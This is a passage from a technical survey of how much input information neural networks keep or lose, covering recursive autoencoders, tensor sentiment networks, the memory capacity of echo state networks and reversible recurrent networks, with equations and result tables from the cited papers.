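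With the unfolding autoencoder, the classifier was right on 76.8% of the test pairs, with an F1 score (which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms) of 83.6. Accuracy was 75.5% with the standard autoencoder and 75.9% with averaging. Always answering "paraphrase" would have scored 66.5%. The network that reconstructed best also classified best, but averaging beat the standard autoencoder even though it could not recover any words. The differences are small, and the unfolding autoencoder's lead over averaging, about 16 of the 1,725 test pairs, could easily be chance.

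The vector for the whole sentence contributed even less. Replacing the grid with the distance between the two sentence vectors gave an accuracy of 74.2%, one percentage point higher than with the hand-made features alone.

### Mixing reconstruction with sentiment

Socher, Pennington and colleagues (2011), in *Semi-Supervised Recursive Autoencoders for Predicting Sentiment Distributions*, trained a single network to reconstruct phrases and predict their sentiment. A classifier at each node computes $d = \text{softmax}(W_{label}\,p)$, where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $t$ holds the correct probabilities, such as (1, 0) for a positive phrase, the error at a node is

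$$E = \alpha E_{rec} + (1-\alpha) E_{cE}, \qquad E_{rec} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c - c' \rVert^2, \qquad E_{cE} = -\sum_k t_k \log d_k$$

Here $c$ stacks the two children and $c' = W_2\,p + b_2$ is their reconstruction. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much reconstruction counts. Leaving out two refinements (a rescaling of $p$ and extra weight for longer phrases), the gradient with respect to the parent vector is

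$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial p} = \alpha\, W_2^T (c' - c) + (1-\alpha)\, W_{label}^T (d - t)$$

Training moves $p$ in the opposite direction. The reconstruction term can point in any direction and usually persists while the decoded children differ from the real ones. The classification term depends only on the error in the label. With two labels, the entries of $d - t$ are equal and opposite, so this term lies along the line defined by the difference between the two rows of $W_{label}$. If the network already assigns the positive label a probability of 0.99 for a positive phrase, then $d - t$ is (−0.01, 0.01), and the classification term nearly vanishes even if the reconstruction is very poor.

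When $\alpha$ is zero, only the classification term remains. The phrase's own label then provides a training signal along only one dimension of a 100-entry vector. Labels higher in the tree also affect the phrase's vector, but only through errors in predicting those labels.

With $\alpha$ at zero, the gradient for $W_2$, $\alpha(c' - c)p^T$, is also zero, so the decoder stops learning as well. The full loss also penalizes large weights, and this penalty now pushes $W_2$ towards zero, along with any part of the composition function that does not help classification. The penalty can therefore remove information about words even though doing so does not reduce the classification error.

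Socher and colleagues got the highest accuracy at $\alpha = 0.2$ on one development split of a set of movie-review sentences. They concluded that classification should dominate, but that some reconstruction prevents overfitting. Their plot covers accuracies from 83% to 87%, so the choice of $\alpha$ changed accuracy by a few points at most.

Part of the gain may also have come from better trees. The network builds its trees without a parser, by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair with the lowest reconstruction error. At $\alpha = 0$, it would choose these pairs using an untrained decoder.

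The full model reached 77.7% on the movie reviews, compared with 77.3% for the best earlier system, and 86.4% on a set of short opinion phrases, compared with 86.1%. Sentiment training also moved apart the vectors for "good" and "bad", which start out similar because the words appear in similar contexts. Socher and colleagues noted that the word vectors came to hold more information about sentiment and less about syntax. The reconstruction term can't restore the lost syntactic information, because it measures error against the altered vectors.

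### A network trained only on sentiment labels

By 2013 the group had far more labels. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) had three people rate the sentiment of each of 215,154 phrases from 11,855 movie-review sentences, so the network had a target at every node. They dropped the reconstruction error after finding in initial experiments that it was "not necessary to obtain high performance" with so much data, but they gave no figures for this comparison.

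Their recursive neural tensor network also has a more powerful composition function. If $x = [b, c]$ stacks two child vectors of length $n$, the $i$-th entry of the parent is

$$p_i = \tanh\left(x^T V^{[i]} x + (Wx)_i\right)$$

Each entry of the parent vector has its own $2n \times 2n$ matrix $V^{[i]}$, and together these matrices form the tensor. The first term is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries from the children's vectors, so one child can change the effect of the other even before the tanh. Without the first term, the formula is the ordinary composition function.

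Products are useful for negation. Suppose one entry is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −1 for "not". Multiplying the entries gives −1 for "not good" and 1 for "not bad". In the ordinary function, "not" shifts both phrases by the same amount before the tanh. Since tanh preserves order, "not good" would still have a higher value than "not bad" in that entry.

The table gives percentages for the tensor network, an ordinary recursive network and a classifier based on counts of single words and word pairs. The last two columns show how often negating a positive sentence switched each model's prediction from positive to negative, and how often negating a negative sentence made the prediction less negative.

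| Model | Five sentiment classes, all phrases | Positive or negative, full sentences | Negated positive | Negated negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word and word-pair counts | 71.0 | 83.1 | 19.0 | 27.3 |
| Ordinary recursive network | 79.0 | 82.4 | 33.3 | 45.5 |
| Tensor network | 80.7 | 85.4 | 71.4 | 81.8 |

The tensor network's largest gains were on negation, although the test had only 21 positive sentences. On 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two halves differ in sentiment, it labelled only 41% correctly, though the ordinary network managed 36%.

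Linear composition would make decoding easier, but in initial experiments, removing the tanh lowered the accuracy of the recursive models by more than 5%. Lewis considered a version without a squashing function that keeps only the products between the two children. It lets people specify the role of words such as "who" by hand, which would make part of the network easier to follow.

The tensor network predicts a sentiment label for every phrase, which gives some insight into its output. In one review sentence, "slow and repetitive parts" comes before "but", and "just enough spice to keep it interesting" comes after it. The network labels the first half negative, and both the second half and the whole sentence positive. The labels show where the sentiment changes and which half prevails. Each label is a separate prediction, computed from the vectors that the network passes up the tree, whereas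 attribution divides a single prediction among the words.

The labels give almost no information about the words, because a choice among five labels carries at most 2.3 bits. They also don't show how the network combines phrases. In "It's definitely not dull", the network labels both "not" and "dull" negative but the sentence neutral, whereas two negative words such as "boring" and "stupid" should make a negative phrase. The labels of the parts therefore don't determine the label of the whole, and the difference between the two cases must be in the vectors.

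A direct test would be to replace one phrase's vector with that of another phrase with the same label, and see whether the labels higher in the tree change. Socher and colleagues did not report doing this or trying to decode the vectors. The network performed best with vectors of only 25 to 35 entries. These can hold less information about the words than the unfolding autoencoder's vectors could, but their size doesn't show that the information was lost.

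### Learning to run composition backwards

Instead of changing how a network learns to compose, one can train a separate inverse. Dinu and Baroni (2014), in *How to make words with vectors*, did this for short phrases with linear functions. For each grammatical relation $R$, such as adjective and noun, they fitted two matrices by least squares:

$$p = W_R[u, v], \qquad [u', v'] = W_R'\,p$$

As in Pollack's network, the phrase vector has half as many dimensions as its two parts together, but the output of $W_R'$ only has to be closer to the right word's vector than to any other word's in the vocabulary. In a test on 200 adjective–noun phrases left out of training, with word vectors from a neural network, $W_R'$ recovered every adjective and noun, choosing from 20,000 of each. With word vectors based on counts of neighbouring words, it recovered 86% of the adjectives and 99% of the nouns.

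Dinu and Baroni also tested phrase vectors learned directly from context rather than produced by a composition function. They treated a phrase such as "red car" as a single word and learned its vector from the contexts in which it appeared. A decomposition matrix recovered 36% of the adjectives and 61% of the nouns from the neural version of these vectors. Most of the errors were synonyms or related phrases, such as "difficult case" for "hard case". A vector can therefore reveal some of a phrase's wording even if training never rewarded keeping it, but it preserves the meaning better than the exact words.

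Applying the decomposition twice gave weaker results. From the vector for "undersea cable", the method produced "cable through ocean" instead of the intended "cable under sea". On 192 such phrases, it got the first noun right 98% of the time, but the preposition only 8% and the second noun 13%. The task was to paraphrase, and the right answer used words that were not in the input, so these low scores don't measure lost information.

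Iyyer, Boyd-Graber and Daumé (2014), in *Generating Sentences from Semantic Vector Space Representations*, went on to full sentences with a non-linear network. They extended the unfolding autoencoder to dependency trees, with a separate matrix for each type of link. For a node with word vector $x_n$ and children $k$, the encoder and decoder compute

$$h_n = \tanh\Big(W_v x_n + \sum_k W_{R(n,k)} h_k + b_1\Big), \qquad u_k = \tanh(D_{R(n,k)} u_n + b_2)$$

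where $R(n,k)$ is the type of link between the node and the child. Decoding starts with the vector at the root, and a last matrix turns each $u_k$ into a word vector.

In "sleepy brown cat", both adjectives have the same link to "cat", so this decoder would return the same word twice. Iyyer and colleagues added a matrix that passes information from each decoded word to the word on its right with the same link. The encoder still uses one matrix for both adjectives, so "sleepy brown cat" and "brown sleepy cat" have identical vectors, a flaw it shares with Ferrone and Zanzotto's additive model. The decoder can therefore at best learn which order is more common.

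They trained the network on 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trivia questions, again with 100-entry vectors. It reconstructed "name this 1922 novel about leopold bloom written by james joyce" as "name this 1906 novel about gottlieb flecknoe inspired by james joyce". The structure and many of the common words survived, but the network rarely recovered names, dates and numbers correctly. Decoding the same vector along a different tree produced "what is this william golding novel by its written writer", which suggests that the original tree had contributed a good deal to the first reconstruction. The paper gives five such examples and reports no overall accuracy.

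These errors are more likely to come from the training objective than from a lack of space. The objective measures the distance between word vectors, and the vectors for 1906 and 1922 are probably close together, so confusing the two years adds little to the loss. Space was probably sufficient, since eleven words from the network's vocabulary of 31,504 amount to at most 164 bits, and 100 entries could hold 1,600 bits even at 16 bits each.

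### Whether reconstruction costs accuracy

Training a network to reconstruct its input appears to reduce classification accuracy only slightly when classification dominates the loss, but this evidence doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost if reconstruction had to be exact. The Stanford group did not report how many sentences its sentiment classifiers could reconstruct, and its unfolding autoencoder became unreliable beyond about five words.

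Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, made the most direct comparison, using images. They trained a classifier $f$ together with a decoder $g$ that tries to rebuild the input $x$ from the output $h_l$ of each of the classifier's $N$ layers. Written as a quantity to minimise, their objective is

$$-\log p(y \mid f(x)) - \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \log p(x \mid g(h_l))$$

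where $y$ is the correct label and $\beta$ sets the weight of reconstruction. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.8% on handwritten digits and from 87.7% to 88.8% on pictures of clothing, and stayed at 90.8% on photographs of celebrities.

The decoder recovers only part of the input, however. Decoded images of celebrities keep the features that matter for the label, such as a hat, but can show a different face shape or hair colour. For one photograph that the classifier got wrong, the hat fades from the decoded images. This suggests that the network lost information about the hat, but Wu and colleagues would need an intervention to show that the loss caused the mistake. Their networks don't have to compress a sentence into one vector, so the result may not carry over to recursive networks.

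Several recent recursive autoencoders are trained more to produce useful vectors than to reconstruct their input exactly. In *StrAE*, Opper, Prokhorov and Siddharth (2023) used a contrastive objective, which makes the vectors in matching pairs similar and those in other pairs dissimilar. This objective rewards keeping phrases distinguishable, which is easier than reproducing their exact words. Their Self-StrAE variant chooses its own merges. Trained on only about 10 million tokens, it performed about as well as models given informative trees. *Self-StrAE at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) explains that the vectors determine the tree, which takes much less memory than searching through possible trees. *Banyan* (2024) builds on this model.

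Accuracy on a single task can also understate the value of keeping more of the input. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) argue that sentence vectors trained on one labelled task may fit that task too closely and transfer unreliably to others. They trained a recursive network on six tasks that need no human labels for the sentences, including generating the words under a node. On seven probing tasks, its vectors held more linguistic information than averages of word vectors or the best existing alternatives. They did not compare this with exact recovery of sentences.

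The clearest conflict between finding grammatical structure and reconstructing sentences appears in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026). Kemal and Lieck train a network to discover the grammar of artificial sentences of two to eight tokens while compressing each sentence into one vector. A strong penalty on the information in the vectors encouraged grammatical trees. Depending on the random starting point, between 1% and 100% of a network's trees for new sentences were valid, and even the networks with the best trees reconstructed sentences poorly. Under the training schedules they tried, no single network produced valid trees and also reconstructed sentences well.

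They avoided this conflict by training in stages. They kept the one-third of the networks whose trees agreed most with the others, combined those trees by voting on individual phrases, and trained a new network on the result. The new network had larger vectors and a penalty one-twentieth as strong. It averaged 93% valid trees and 93% exact reconstruction on new sentences. The conflict therefore arose when a network had to find the trees while using smaller vectors. Given the trees and larger vectors, a network could both produce valid trees and reconstruct sentences exactly, at least when the sentences were very short.

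## Echo state networks: memory measured against non-linear computation

Training shaped the composition functions of the Stanford networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost wording is due to non-linearity. Echo state networks avoid this problem. They are recurrent networks with random, fixed weights, and training fits only a linear readout, which computes the output as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. If such a network loses part of its input, the cause must be the update itself.

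Herbert Jaeger introduced the design in 2001. For one input number $u(t)$ per step, the update is

$$x(t) = \tanh(\rho W x(t-1) + \iota v\, u(t))$$

Here $W$ and $v$ are random, the feedback gain $\rho$ scales the influence of the previous state, and the input gain $\iota$ scales that of the new input. Designers choose the gains so that two copies of the network given the same inputs end up in the same state, even if they start in different ones. Otherwise the output would depend on the starting state as well as the inputs.

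### Scoring a network on functions of its past inputs

To measure what the state contains, researchers feed the network independent random inputs between −1 and 1 and record its states. They then choose a target $z(t)$, which can be any function of the past inputs, and fit the readout weights $w$ by least squares. The capacity for that target is

$$C[z] = 1 - \frac{\min_w \langle (z - w \cdot x)^2 \rangle}{\langle z^2 \rangle}$$

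where the angle brackets average over time. It is 1 if some weighted sum of the state's entries reproduces the target exactly, and 0 if no weighted sum does better than always answering zero.

A high capacity for the target $u(t-3)$ means that a linear readout can recover the input from three steps ago. For the target $u(t-2)\,u(t-3)$, the network itself has to retain both inputs and combine them non-linearly, because a linear readout cannot multiply them.

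A network without the tanh has zero capacity for this product because its state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the product is uncorrelated with each of them. The tanh network above also has zero capacity for it, because flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the state but leaves the product unchanged. Adding a constant bias inside the tanh removes this symmetry.

Jaeger considered only targets of the first type. He proved that the capacities for all delays add up to at most $N$, the number of units, and that networks without a tanh generally reach this limit (as recounted in Inubushi and Yoshimura, 2017, *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*). Tanh networks tend to fall short of it, which made them seem to have poorer memory.

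### Why the capacities add up to at most N

In 2012 Joni Dambre and colleagues extended the bound to non-linear targets. They used orthogonal targets, meaning that the product of any two different targets has an average of zero. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, suitable targets are products of Legendre polynomials of the past inputs, such as $u$, $(3u^2-1)/2$ and $(5u^3-3u)/2$. The degree of a target is the total degree of its factors, so $u(t-3)$ has degree 1 and $u(t-2)\,u(t-3)$ has degree 2.

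They proved that, in the limit of unlimited data, the capacities for any set of orthogonal targets add up to at most $N$, the number of state variables. The sum is exactly $N$ if the set of targets is complete, no state variable is a weighted sum of the others, and the network has fading memory, so that sufficiently old inputs have almost no effect.

The reason is geometric. Recording one state variable for $T$ steps gives a vector with $T$ entries. The $N$ state variables give $N$ such vectors, and every output that a linear readout can produce lies in the space they span, which has at most $N$ dimensions. The best readout is the projection of the target onto this space, and the capacity is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of the target. Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, and scale each target $y_l$ to length 1. Then

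$$\sum_l C[y_l] = \sum_l \sum_{i=1}^{N} (e_i \cdot y_l)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_l (e_i \cdot y_l)^2 \le N$$

The last step uses Bessel's inequality. The targets are perpendicular to each other, so the squared projections of $e_i$ onto them add up to at most the squared length of $e_i$, which is 1. If the set of targets is complete, this sum is exactly 1 for each $e_i$, so the total is $N$.

A network that uses more of its capacity on non-linear functions therefore has less left for linear memory.

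### How 50 units divide their capacity

Dambre and her co-authors tested the theorem on an echo state network with 50 units. In *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory* (2023), Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues repeated the test over a wide range of input and feedback gains. While the feedback gain was below 1, the total capacity stayed close to 50 at every input gain, but its composition changed. With weak inputs, the network mostly computed linear functions and used inputs from far in the past. As the input gain rose, capacity moved to degrees 3, 5 and higher, and to shorter delays.

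The shift occurs because tanh is almost linear for small values. *Exploring Transfer Function Nonlinearity in Echo State Networks* (2015) found that a 50-unit tanh network had the same linear memory as a network without the tanh when the input gain was below 0.05.

With weak inputs, raising the feedback gain above 1 lowered the total capacity, but the longest delay with any measurable capacity kept growing until the gain reached 1.13. Haruna and Nakajima (2019) also found, in a theoretical analysis of large networks (*Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos in driven random recurrent networks*), that the recurrent connections contribute most to memory when input stabilizes a network that would otherwise be unstable.

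Some tasks need this move towards non-linear functions. Matsumura and Haga (2025), in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, tested whether networks could detect if the current bit differed from the bit ten steps earlier. A network without the tanh scores zero on this task at any size. Tanh networks also scored zero with very weak inputs, then improved abruptly once the input gain passed a threshold. They failed again when strong inputs saturated the units or strong feedback made the network chaotic. The threshold grew with the cube root of the noise in the network, as expected if the cubic term of tanh, its first non-linear term, has to rise above the noise.

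Noise matters because non-linear functions account for little of the state's variation. Abdalla and Rontani (2026), in *Organization of computation in reservoir computing*, measured this in 10,000 random networks of 50 units. The table's last column gives the share of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries) that represents functions of each degree.

| Degree | Share of capacity, no bias | Share of capacity, with bias | Share of energy, with bias |
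| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (linear memory) | 21% | 18% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 36% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 68% | 35% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 11% | 2% | 0.07% |

In the networks with a bias, functions of degree 2 made up over a third of the capacity but about 1/400 of the energy. Functions of the first three degrees stood out from the noise when the signal was 1,000 times as strong, but noise hid most of the non-linear functions when the signal was only twice as strong.

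### When the input is converted and when it is lost

The constant total means that a non-linear network transforms its input rather than losing it, but only while the conditions of the theorem hold. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, proved that changing only the scale of the inputs can reduce a network's linear memory from $N$ to 1. They used inputs of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ and a squashing function that is exactly linear near zero and exactly −1 or 1 far from it. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the network is linear and its memory is $N$. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the latest input alone determines whether each unit is at −1 or 1, so the memory is 1.

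In the second case the whole state has only two possible values, so no decoder can recover earlier inputs. The $N$ state variables are identical up to sign, which violates the linear independence condition. The total capacity for all functions is also 1, so the lost memory has not turned into non-linear computation.

Ballarin and his co-authors conclude that linear memory capacity "has no practical value", because it depends on the inputs as much as on the network. That is a good reason not to rank designs by memory capacity, but it can still show what a linear readout recovers from a particular network with particular inputs.

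### What a linear readout misses

Capacity measures only what a weighted sum of the state's entries can recover, which can be much less than the state contains. The one-unit network from the first section, without its tanh, has the update $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the inputs are random bits and the readout may add a constant, the network's capacity is 0.75 for the current input, 0.19 for the previous one and 0.05 for the one before that. The capacities for all delays add up to 1, as the theorem requires. Yet the same state, stored in steps of 1/128, holds the last eight inputs exactly, as binary digits. The information a state can store is therefore limited by its number of bits, not by the total capacity. Some trained networks use codes that no linear readout can separate.

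Non-linear readouts can also do better on practical tasks. Ookubo and Inubushi (2024), in *Reservoir Computing with Generalized Readout based on Generalized Synchronization*, used echo state networks to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. If the network's state is an injective function of the system's state, the ideal readout has to invert that function, and the inverse is generally non-linear. They therefore let the readout weigh products of pairs of state entries as well as single entries. With 40 units, this cut the prediction error to about a hundredth of the linear readout's. The theorem still applies, but the readout now weighs 860 quantities (40 entries and 820 products), so the bound rises from 40 to 860.

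Inubushi and Yoshimura nevertheless argue that non-linearity degrades memory for every type of readout. They follow the effect of a small change in one input. In a one-unit network with recurrent weight $a$, a difference $\delta_0$ in the state becomes, after $n$ steps,

$$\delta_n = a^n \Big( \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \phi'_j \Big)\, \delta_0$$

where $\phi'_j$ is the slope of the squashing function at step $j$. Without squashing, every slope is 1 and the final difference is a fixed multiple of the original one. With tanh, the slopes depend on the other inputs. Inubushi and Yoshimura treat them as noise, and information theory then implies that $\delta_n$ carries no more information about $\delta_0$ than it would in the linear network.

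In the one-unit tanh network, changing the first input from 0 to 1 changes the final state by 0.180 if the next two inputs are both 0, but by only 0.013 if they are both 1. Without the tanh, the change would be 0.25 in both cases.

However, the slopes are noise only to a decoder that does not know the later inputs. A decoder that works backwards recovers the later inputs first and can then calculate the slopes, which is why all eight sequences in that example were recoverable. The argument explains why recovering old inputs becomes harder and more sensitive to rounding, but it does not prove that a decoder with access to the exact state must fail.

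### Mixed units, rotations and delays

Several designs are meant to avoid the trade-off, although none can raise the total capacity of a linear readout above $N$. Inubushi and Yoshimura mixed linear units with tanh units, so that some could store the input while others transformed it. In a network of 100 units predicting the output of a chaotic laser three steps ahead, making about a tenth of the units linear halved the error. On a benchmark that requires multiplying the current input by the input $m$ steps earlier, the best mixture cut the error to 0.8% of the all-tanh network's when $m$ was 1, but made almost no difference when $m$ was 10.

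Ceni and Gallicchio (2023), in *Edge of Stability Echo State Network*, gave every unit a linear and a non-linear part:

$$x(t) = \beta \tanh(\rho W x(t-1) + \iota v\, u(t)) + (1-\beta)\, O\, x(t-1)$$

The random matrix $O$ is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the old state without shrinking it. With 100 units and $\beta = 0.05$, the new network's linear memory averaged 98.4, compared with 30.4 for an ordinary echo state network. A second test used a strongly non-linear function of a single past input, $\sin(\nu u(t-\tau))$, as the target. The new network's normalised error stayed below 0.5 for delays of up to 16 steps, while the ordinary network's was above 0.5 from a delay of 4.

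These two results come from different settings. A network with a linear memory of 98.4 has a capacity of less than 2 left for all non-linear functions combined. For the second test, Ceni and Gallicchio searched 100 random settings for each target. The best setting they report, for a delay of ten steps, had $\beta = 0.18$ and a much higher input gain. The design makes it easier to choose between memory and non-linearity, but one network cannot maximize both.

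Their results also show that a high total does not guarantee that a network can accurately recover any one input. A tanh network with an orthogonal recurrent matrix had a linear memory of 89.4, yet it could not accurately reproduce even the input from one step earlier. Its total came from weak correlations with many past inputs.

Iacob and Dambre (2024), in *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks*, placed the units in a two-dimensional space and made signals take longer to travel between units that are further apart. They accept that total capacity is fixed and aim to put it where a task needs it. An ordinary echo state network has less capacity for inputs further back in time, whereas a delay network's capacity can peak at, say, 14 steps back and be small at shorter lags.

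Iacob and Dambre tested 200-unit networks on detecting whether the current bit differed from an earlier one. The optimised delay networks made fewer than one error in 1,000 for gaps of up to 14 steps, while ordinary networks performed close to chance at 12. However, the delay networks have extra storage, because signals still travelling between units carry past states that the readout cannot access.

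### Separating the network from its encoder

A capacity can also reflect processing that happened before the input reached the network. If an encoder squares each input, a network that only remembers the encoder's output appears to compute squares. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues encountered this problem with networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. One of their encoders stimulated a different group of neurons for each input value. This encoding is a highly non-linear function of the input.

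Their refinement measures the encoder's capacities separately, then removes every capacity that could come even partly from remembering the encoder's output. The remainder is a lower bound on what the network itself computes. This correction reduced the measured capacity of a randomly connected spiking network from 68.6% of its maximum to 2.5%, and that of a more detailed model of a small piece of cortex from 11% to 4%, which reversed the ranking of the two networks.

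Even a corrected capacity shows only that a linear readout could recover a function from the state, and a particular readout may not use it. Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima (2019), in *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems*, showed that the capacities correspond to the coefficients of an expansion of the state in polynomials of the past inputs. Because the output is a weighted sum of the state's entries, combining the signed coefficients with the readout weights would, in principle, give the output as an explicit polynomial in the past inputs. This would show how the output depends on each past input without first decoding the sequence, although the number of possible terms grows very quickly with the degree and the delay.

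## Reversible recurrent networks and the need to forget

The updates of an echo state network are random, not designed to be easy to undo. MacKay and colleagues designed recurrent networks whose updates have an exact inverse, and found that these networks did badly at ordinary tasks unless they could also forget.

Reversible recurrent networks were designed to save memory during training. The usual training algorithm works backwards through a sequence and uses the hidden state from every step, so the computer has to store all the states. If it could calculate each state from the next one, it would have to store only the last.

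### An update that runs backwards

MacKay and his co-authors split the hidden state of a GRU into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and updated one after the other:

$$a_t = u_t \odot a_{t-1} + (1-u_t) \odot c_t, \qquad b_t = v_t \odot b_{t-1} + (1-v_t) \odot d_t$$

The gate $u_t$ and the candidate $c_t$ depend only on the input $x_t$ and the old half $b_{t-1}$. The gate $v_t$ and the candidate $d_t$ depend only on $x_t$ and the new half $a_t$. Anyone who has $a_t$, $b_t$ and $x_t$ can therefore compute $v_t$ and $d_t$ again and solve for $b_{t-1}$, then use $b_{t-1}$ to compute $u_t$ and $c_t$ and solve for $a_{t-1}$:

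$$b_{t-1} = \frac{b_t - (1-v_t) \odot d_t}{v_t}, \qquad a_{t-1} = \frac{a_t - (1-u_t) \odot c_t}{u_t}$$

The divisions are entry by entry, and they are always possible because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0.

In exact arithmetic, the network can be reversed despite its non-linearity. The tanh only helps determine how much to add to each half of the hidden state, and the reverse pass recomputes that amount by running the same function forwards, without inverting the tanh.

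The LSTM needed one more change to be reversible, because its output state, $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, completely replaces the previous output state, which then cannot be recovered. MacKay and his co-authors split this network in two as well, and added a gate $p_t$ that keeps part of the old output state, so that $h_t = p_t \odot h_{t-1} + o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$.

Both inverses require the input $x_t$, so they don't by themselves recover the text from the state. They recover the earlier hidden states from the last state and the text, which is enough for training because the text is always available.

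### How a gate destroys bits

On a real computer, multiplying by the gate loses information. Halving a fixed-point number, which the computer stores as an integer, drops its last bit. In general, a gate value of $u$ discards $\log_2(1/u)$ bits, which is 2 bits at 0.25 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. Reversing the step means dividing by the gate value. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any error, so 20 such steps multiply a rounding error by about a million.

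The simplest cure is to remove the multiplication:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + (1-u_t) \odot c_t$$

and likewise for $b$. Subtraction undoes fixed-point addition exactly, so this network loses nothing. It also can't forget anything.

MacKay and his co-authors used a very easy task to show why recurrent networks need to forget. The network reads random tokens and must output each one a step later. An ordinary recurrent network can do this with a handful of units because it can overwrite each token with the next.

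Suppose an exactly reversible network has learned the task. Just after it reads the last token, its state must determine that token, since otherwise the network could not output it at the next step. An observer can therefore read the token from the state and use it in the inverse update to recover the previous state. Repeating this recovers every token back to the start of the sequence, so the final state must determine the whole sequence, although the task only requires the network to remember one token at a time. Because a state of fixed size holds a limited number of bits, the network must fail once the sequence is long enough.

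This argument doesn't depend on whether the update is linear. It also conflicts with Ferrone and Zanzotto's point about training, because nothing in the repeat task rewards keeping old tokens, and the network keeps them only because its update cannot discard them.

### Networks that could not forget

To test the argument, MacKay and his co-authors trained no-forgetting GRUs to repeat sequences made from eight possible tokens. The table compares them with the LSTMs from the earlier memorisation test by the average number of tokens each network got right.

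| Hidden units | Sequence length | No-forgetting GRU, repeating | LSTM, memorising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 50 | 27.3 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 35 | 35.0 | 20.6 |
| 32 | 50 | 47.9 | 21.5 |

The smaller no-forgetting networks failed at the repeat task, as predicted. The 32-unit network repeated 35 tokens almost without error, so its final state must have held nearly all of the sequence's 105 bits. For networks that made mistakes, the count probably overstates what an observer could recover, because one wrong token spoils the rest of the reversal.

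The no-forgetting GRU also used its units more efficiently. With 8 units, it got more of a 50-token sequence right than the LSTM did with 16, and MacKay and his co-authors report that it needed considerably fewer units than ordinary GRUs too. They suspect this is because repeating is easier for it to learn. It only has to learn to output the latest token, and its update handles the remembering, while the LSTM has to learn to carry tokens across many steps.

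The no-forgetting networks were worse at predicting words in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, than even plain recurrent networks without gates. The usual score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best no-forgetting GRU reached a perplexity of 110 on its training text without any regularization to limit overfitting, whereas ordinary models can reach 50 on that text even with heavy regularization.

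It is less clear that lack of space explains this second failure. The one-layer language models in the paper had 650 units, which at 32 bits each could hold over 1,500 words from Penn Treebank's 10,000-word vocabulary. A more immediate problem was that the no-forgetting networks' hidden states grew very quickly during training. MacKay and his co-authors tried penalising large states, different optimisers and better starting weights, but none of these closed the gap. The repeat task shows that a network of fixed size can't keep everything forever, and the language results show that no-forgetting networks are hard to train long before they reach that limit.

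### Keeping the forgotten bits in a buffer

The alternative is to let the network forget and to store the lost bits somewhere else. MacKay and his co-authors adapted a method that Dougal Maclaurin and co-authors had published in 2015. Suppose the gate value is 3/4. Multiplying by 3/4 squeezes every four neighbouring integers into three, so the new value can't distinguish all four. The method divides the old integer by 4 and puts the remainder in a buffer. It then multiplies the result by 3 and moves as much as possible from the buffer back into the state. Starting with an empty buffer, this gives:

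| Old value | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New value | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Buffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both 12 and 15 become 9, and the buffer stores the information needed to distinguish them. On average, the buffer grows by $\log_2(1/u)$ bits per step, exactly the amount the gate discards.

As a side effect, the new value in the example is inexact. It is 9, but three quarters of 15 is 11.25. MacKay and his co-authors made this error negligible by storing the state with 23 binary places and the gate with only 10, which keeps the error below $2^{-13}$. They also tried a simpler scheme in which the gate could only discard whole bits, but it raised perplexity on Penn Treebank by 4 to 10 points.

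The next table compares ordinary networks with reversible ones that could forget at most 3 bits per unit per step. The last column shows the factor by which the reversible networks reduced hidden-state memory on Penn Treebank. WikiText-2 is a larger and harder text collection than Penn Treebank.

| Network | Penn Treebank, ordinary | Penn Treebank, reversible | WikiText-2, ordinary | WikiText-2, reversible | Memory saving |
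| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU, 1 layer | 82.2 | 81.1 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 10.8 |
| GRU, 2 layers | 81.5 | 83.8 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 12.0 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 78.0 | 79.4 | 89.3 | 94.5 | 10.1 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 73.0 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 10.0 |

On Penn Treebank, the two kinds of network performed about equally well. MacKay and his co-authors reported that the reversible networks lagged by 2 to 5 points on WikiText-2, but nearly all of that gap came from the LSTMs.

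The reported 10- to 15-fold memory savings apply when forgetting is limited to 2 or 3 bits. Without a limit, the savings were about 5- to 6-fold. A limit of 1 bit was too strict, since it raised the GRU's perplexity by 4 to 5 points and made the LSTM unstable. Each backward step also took two to three times as much computation as usual.

Recovering an earlier state now requires the buffer and the text as well as the final state. The buffer is also a very inefficient record of the input. At a 10.8-fold memory saving, it takes about 3 bits per unit per step, or roughly 1,900 bits per word for 650 units, whereas the word itself takes fewer than 14 bits.

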